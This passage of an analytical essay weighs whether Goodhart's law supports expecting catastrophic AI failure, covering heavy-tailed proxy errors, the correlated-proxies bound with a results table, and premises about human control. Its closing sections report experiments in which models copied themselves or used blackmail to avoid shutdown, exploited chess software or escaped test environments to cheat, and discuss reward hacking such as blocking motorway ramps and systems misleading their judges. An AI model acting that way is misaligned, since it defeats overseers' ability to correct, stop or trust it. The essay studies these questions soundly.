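So people can sometimes locate a breaking point before they rely on a proxy, contrary to the fifth step of Maier and colleagues' argument. However, they need examples whose true value they know, and the check works only for as much pressure as those examples can represent. A check on 32 answers gives no guarantee about best-of-1,000. Small changes to the setup can also invalidate the check. In another experiment, a reward model called Tulu scored 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When it received the question and the answer in the usual format, selection did no detectable harm. When it received only the answer, accuracy peaked at best-of-4 and had fallen by 6 points at best-of-256. The change of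 format may have caused this, since hiding the question while keeping the format did not have the same effect.

### From "unknown" to "probably heavy"

Suppose nobody can measure the error's tail in an advanced system. Maier and colleagues write that without a mathematical description of the gap between goal and proxy, developers can't distinguish it from the gaps that lead to failure. This is true, but developers can't distinguish it from harmless gaps either, so their ignorance alone supports only uncertainty about whether the system will fail.

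Their positive reason for expecting a heavy tail is that the error can grow in many directions. This has some force, because if the error is a sum of independent parts, one heavy-tailed part is enough to make the whole sum heavy-tailed. With 100 parts and a 2 percent chance for each, the chance of at least one heavy tail is 87 percent. But the goal has many parts too. If it also has 100 with the same chances, it is just as likely to have a heavy tail, and the theorems then depend on which tail is heavier. Concluding that the error's tail is probably heavier requires a reason to think that errors have more extreme values than the things people care about. They may, since an error can be any mistake at all while limits on time and resources apply to most good things, but this is a reasonable guess rather than a measurement.

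It is also unclear which distribution to measure. Kwa and colleagues sampled texts from one model. Maier and colleagues apply the theorems to the range of models that a training procedure might produce, and treat harder training as selection among them. To measure the tail of that distribution, a developer would have to train a system thousands of times and find out how good each version really was, which nobody can afford to do with a leading model. The theorem's condition is therefore unverified for the systems to which Maier and colleagues apply it, and is likely to remain so.

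### A guarantee that needs no assumption about tails

Developers can also try to stay where the proxy is known to work. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a base policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before optimization. People usually choose a proxy because it goes along with the goal in ordinary behaviour, so they assume a positive correlation, r, between the two under the base policy. They then prove a lower limit on how much a new policy improves the goal:

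gain in goal ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy - √((1 - r²)χ²)].

Both gains are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. It is the average of q/p - 1 over situation-action pairs drawn from the new policy, where q is how often the new policy reaches a given pair and p is how often the base policy does.

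To prove this, we measure the goal and the proxy in standard deviations. The part of the proxy that the goal does not explain is then the proxy minus r times the goal, and its variance under the base policy is 1 - r². A change of policy can shift the average of any quantity by at most the square root of its variance times χ², so it can shift the average of this part by at most √((1 - r²)χ²). If the proxy's average rises by more than that, the goal's average must have risen too.

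The employer's test has a correlation of 0.89 with ability. If she takes the top half of applicants, χ² is 1, and the theorem guarantees that their ability averages at least 0.39 standard deviations above the mean. For the top 10 percent the guarantee is 0.46. The guarantee falls to zero at about the top 4 percent, and for the top 1 percent the theorem allows an average as low as 2 standard deviations below the mean. Her hires from the top 1 percent average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, because luck on her test is normal and independent of ability. The theorem guarantees less because it also covers errors with any other tail and any dependence on the goal.

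The guarantee lapses if the new policy does anything that the base policy never does. It is also useless for most innovations. Suppose an AI system does something on 1 occasion in 100 that its base policy does on 1 in a billion. χ² is then about 100,000, and with the employer's correlation, the proxy would have to rise by more than 141 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any improvement. A system asked to find a cancer treatment that nobody has thought of would have to leave the region where the guarantee holds. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that, even inside this region, the theorem sometimes can't guarantee an improvement for any of the better policies that exist.

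They tested the idea in five simulated settings. In one, an AI system controlled some of the cars on a motorway. The goal was short journeys for everyone, and the proxy was average speed. The system learned to block the entry ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved quickly while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. The table gives the goal's value in each setting, where higher is better. "Proxy with penalty" means optimization with a penalty on χ², and "Goal itself" means a system trained directly on the goal.

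| Setting | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Goal itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | -2.28 | -57.38 | -1.15 | -0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | -12.26 | -29.57 | -11.17 | -2.65 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | -72.6 | -599.0 | -47.6 | -43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimizing the proxy alone ended on rung 5 in every setting, and the penalty turned every loss into a gain. Neither result is a fair estimate of how often this happens, because the settings were mostly known examples of reward hacking and the table reports results for whichever penalty strength did best on the goal. A developer who can't measure the goal would have to use the theory to choose the strength, and that requires a good estimate of r.

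### A certain theorem with uncertain conditions

A law can justify a lot of confidence when people can check its conditions, as they can with conservation of energy. If an inventor claims that a machine does useful work forever without fuel, a physicist can reject the claim without understanding the design, because a closed system can't produce energy. Anyone can check whether the system is closed by looking for a hidden battery or measuring the heat flowing in, and these checks don't depend on whether the machine works.

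The theorems about proxies are at least as certain as conservation of energy, since they are mathematics, but it is harder to check whether their conditions hold. Finding out how the error behaves among untried options requires measuring the goal for those options, and people use a proxy because this is difficult. Yudkowsky compares alignment to building a rocket, where enormous pressures break parts that would survive in ordinary engineering. But a rocket engineer can put a valve on a test stand and raise the pressure until it breaks. AI developers can do something similar with gold models and checkable questions, but a full-strength test of a system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe could cause one.

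A proof that certain conditions lead to failure does not show how likely those conditions are. Suppose a theorem proves that the goal will fall if the proxy badly overrates some poor options, the optimizer is strong enough to reach them, and nobody corrects the proxy first. To use invented numbers, if each condition has a probability of 50 percent given the ones before it, the probability that all three hold is 12.5 percent. At 90 percent each it is 73 percent, and at 20 percent each it is 0.8 percent. A better proof would not change these figures, because the theorem is already certain in all three cases.

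The goal might also fall when the conditions don't hold. In general,

P(fall) = P(conditions) + P(no conditions) × P(fall without them).

If the conditions hold with a probability of 12.5 percent and the goal falls in 10 percent of the remaining cases, the total risk is about 21 percent. About two fifths of that comes from cases where the theorem doesn't apply. Someone who doubts that the conditions hold therefore has little reason from this argument to think the risk is large, but that doubt doesn't show that the risk is small.

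### From a falling goal to a catastrophe

Even a certain fall in the goal would not amount to a catastrophe. An argument that starts from Goodhart's law needs at least four more premises:

1. The goal falls well below where it started, so people lose more than the gains from optimization.
2. The loss affects something essential, such as health or political freedom, and not just the quality of a product.
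3. The system has enough power in the world to cause this loss on a large scale.
4. People fail to notice in time, or they notice and can't stop the system or repair the damage.

These premises aren't independent. A system powerful enough to satisfy the third is also harder to stop, so multiplying four separate estimates would give too low a probability that all four hold. But each premise needs its own evidence, and in most past cases the first or the fourth didn't hold. Marklund and colleagues, who think catastrophe is a serious possibility, write that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that developers can typically fix them by changing the objective.

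Maier and colleagues support the fourth premise with instrumental convergence, the idea that some subgoals, such as staying switched on, acquiring resources and keeping people from changing the system's goals, are useful for almost any final goal. Training for high performance would therefore favour systems that resist control. They argue that adding a rule against this wouldn't solve the problem, because the rule would be another imperfect proxy and training would not guarantee that the system followed it.

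Their conclusion depends mostly on the premise that a capable system would resist correction, and that premise has little to do with tails. If a system did resist, even a modest difference between its goals and ours could be dangerous. Otherwise, people could stop it once they saw outcomes getting worse by the intended goal, and strong Goodhart would be harmful but recoverable.

Critics have therefore concentrated on control. Marklund and colleagues cite two optimists, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2023), as part of a considerable disagreement about how likely such scenarios are. Belrose and Pope point out that developers can inspect and adjust every parameter of a model and test it in as many situations as they like, which no employer can do with a human worker. In terms of Goodhart's law, developers can keep correcting the proxy. The best reply is that a developer can read billions of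 parameters without learning where the errors are, and that corrections based on human judgement fail if the system has learned to mislead the judges.

The philosopher David Thorstad questions the mathematical support for instrumental convergence in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), which Maier and colleagues list among works that dispute that instrumental convergence is inevitable. As with Goodhart's law, a theorem about power-seeking depends on conditions that real systems may not meet. Maier and colleagues rely on a theorem about optimal policies, but by the first step of their own argument, no trained model is optimal.

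Defenders can answer that they no longer depend on theorems alone. Maier and colleagues point to experiments in which models tried to copy themselves elsewhere or used blackmail to avoid being shut down. In another, researchers told reasoning models to win against a chess program, and some models exploited flaws in the game's software once they judged that they couldn't win fairly. More recent agents have broken out of their test environments to cheat on benchmarks. Most of the experiments used staged situations, so they don't show how common such behaviour would be, but they do show that it is possible, and critics can no longer dismiss it as pure speculation.

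The defenders' best argument works even if failure is unlikely. If losing control of an AI system would be irreversible, and 1,000 times as bad as giving up the benefits of further optimization, then a limit is worthwhile whenever it lowers the probability of losing control by more than 0.1 percentage points. On this view, Maier and colleagues need only a risk that nobody can rule out and a limit that reduces it, even if strong Goodhart is not the default. Critics can reply that further optimization may lead to medical treatments that would save millions of lives, which would make the ratio far smaller than 1,000. They can also object that a badly chosen limit might sacrifice large benefits and remove very little risk. Goodhart's law doesn't determine the ratio or how much a limit reduces the risk.
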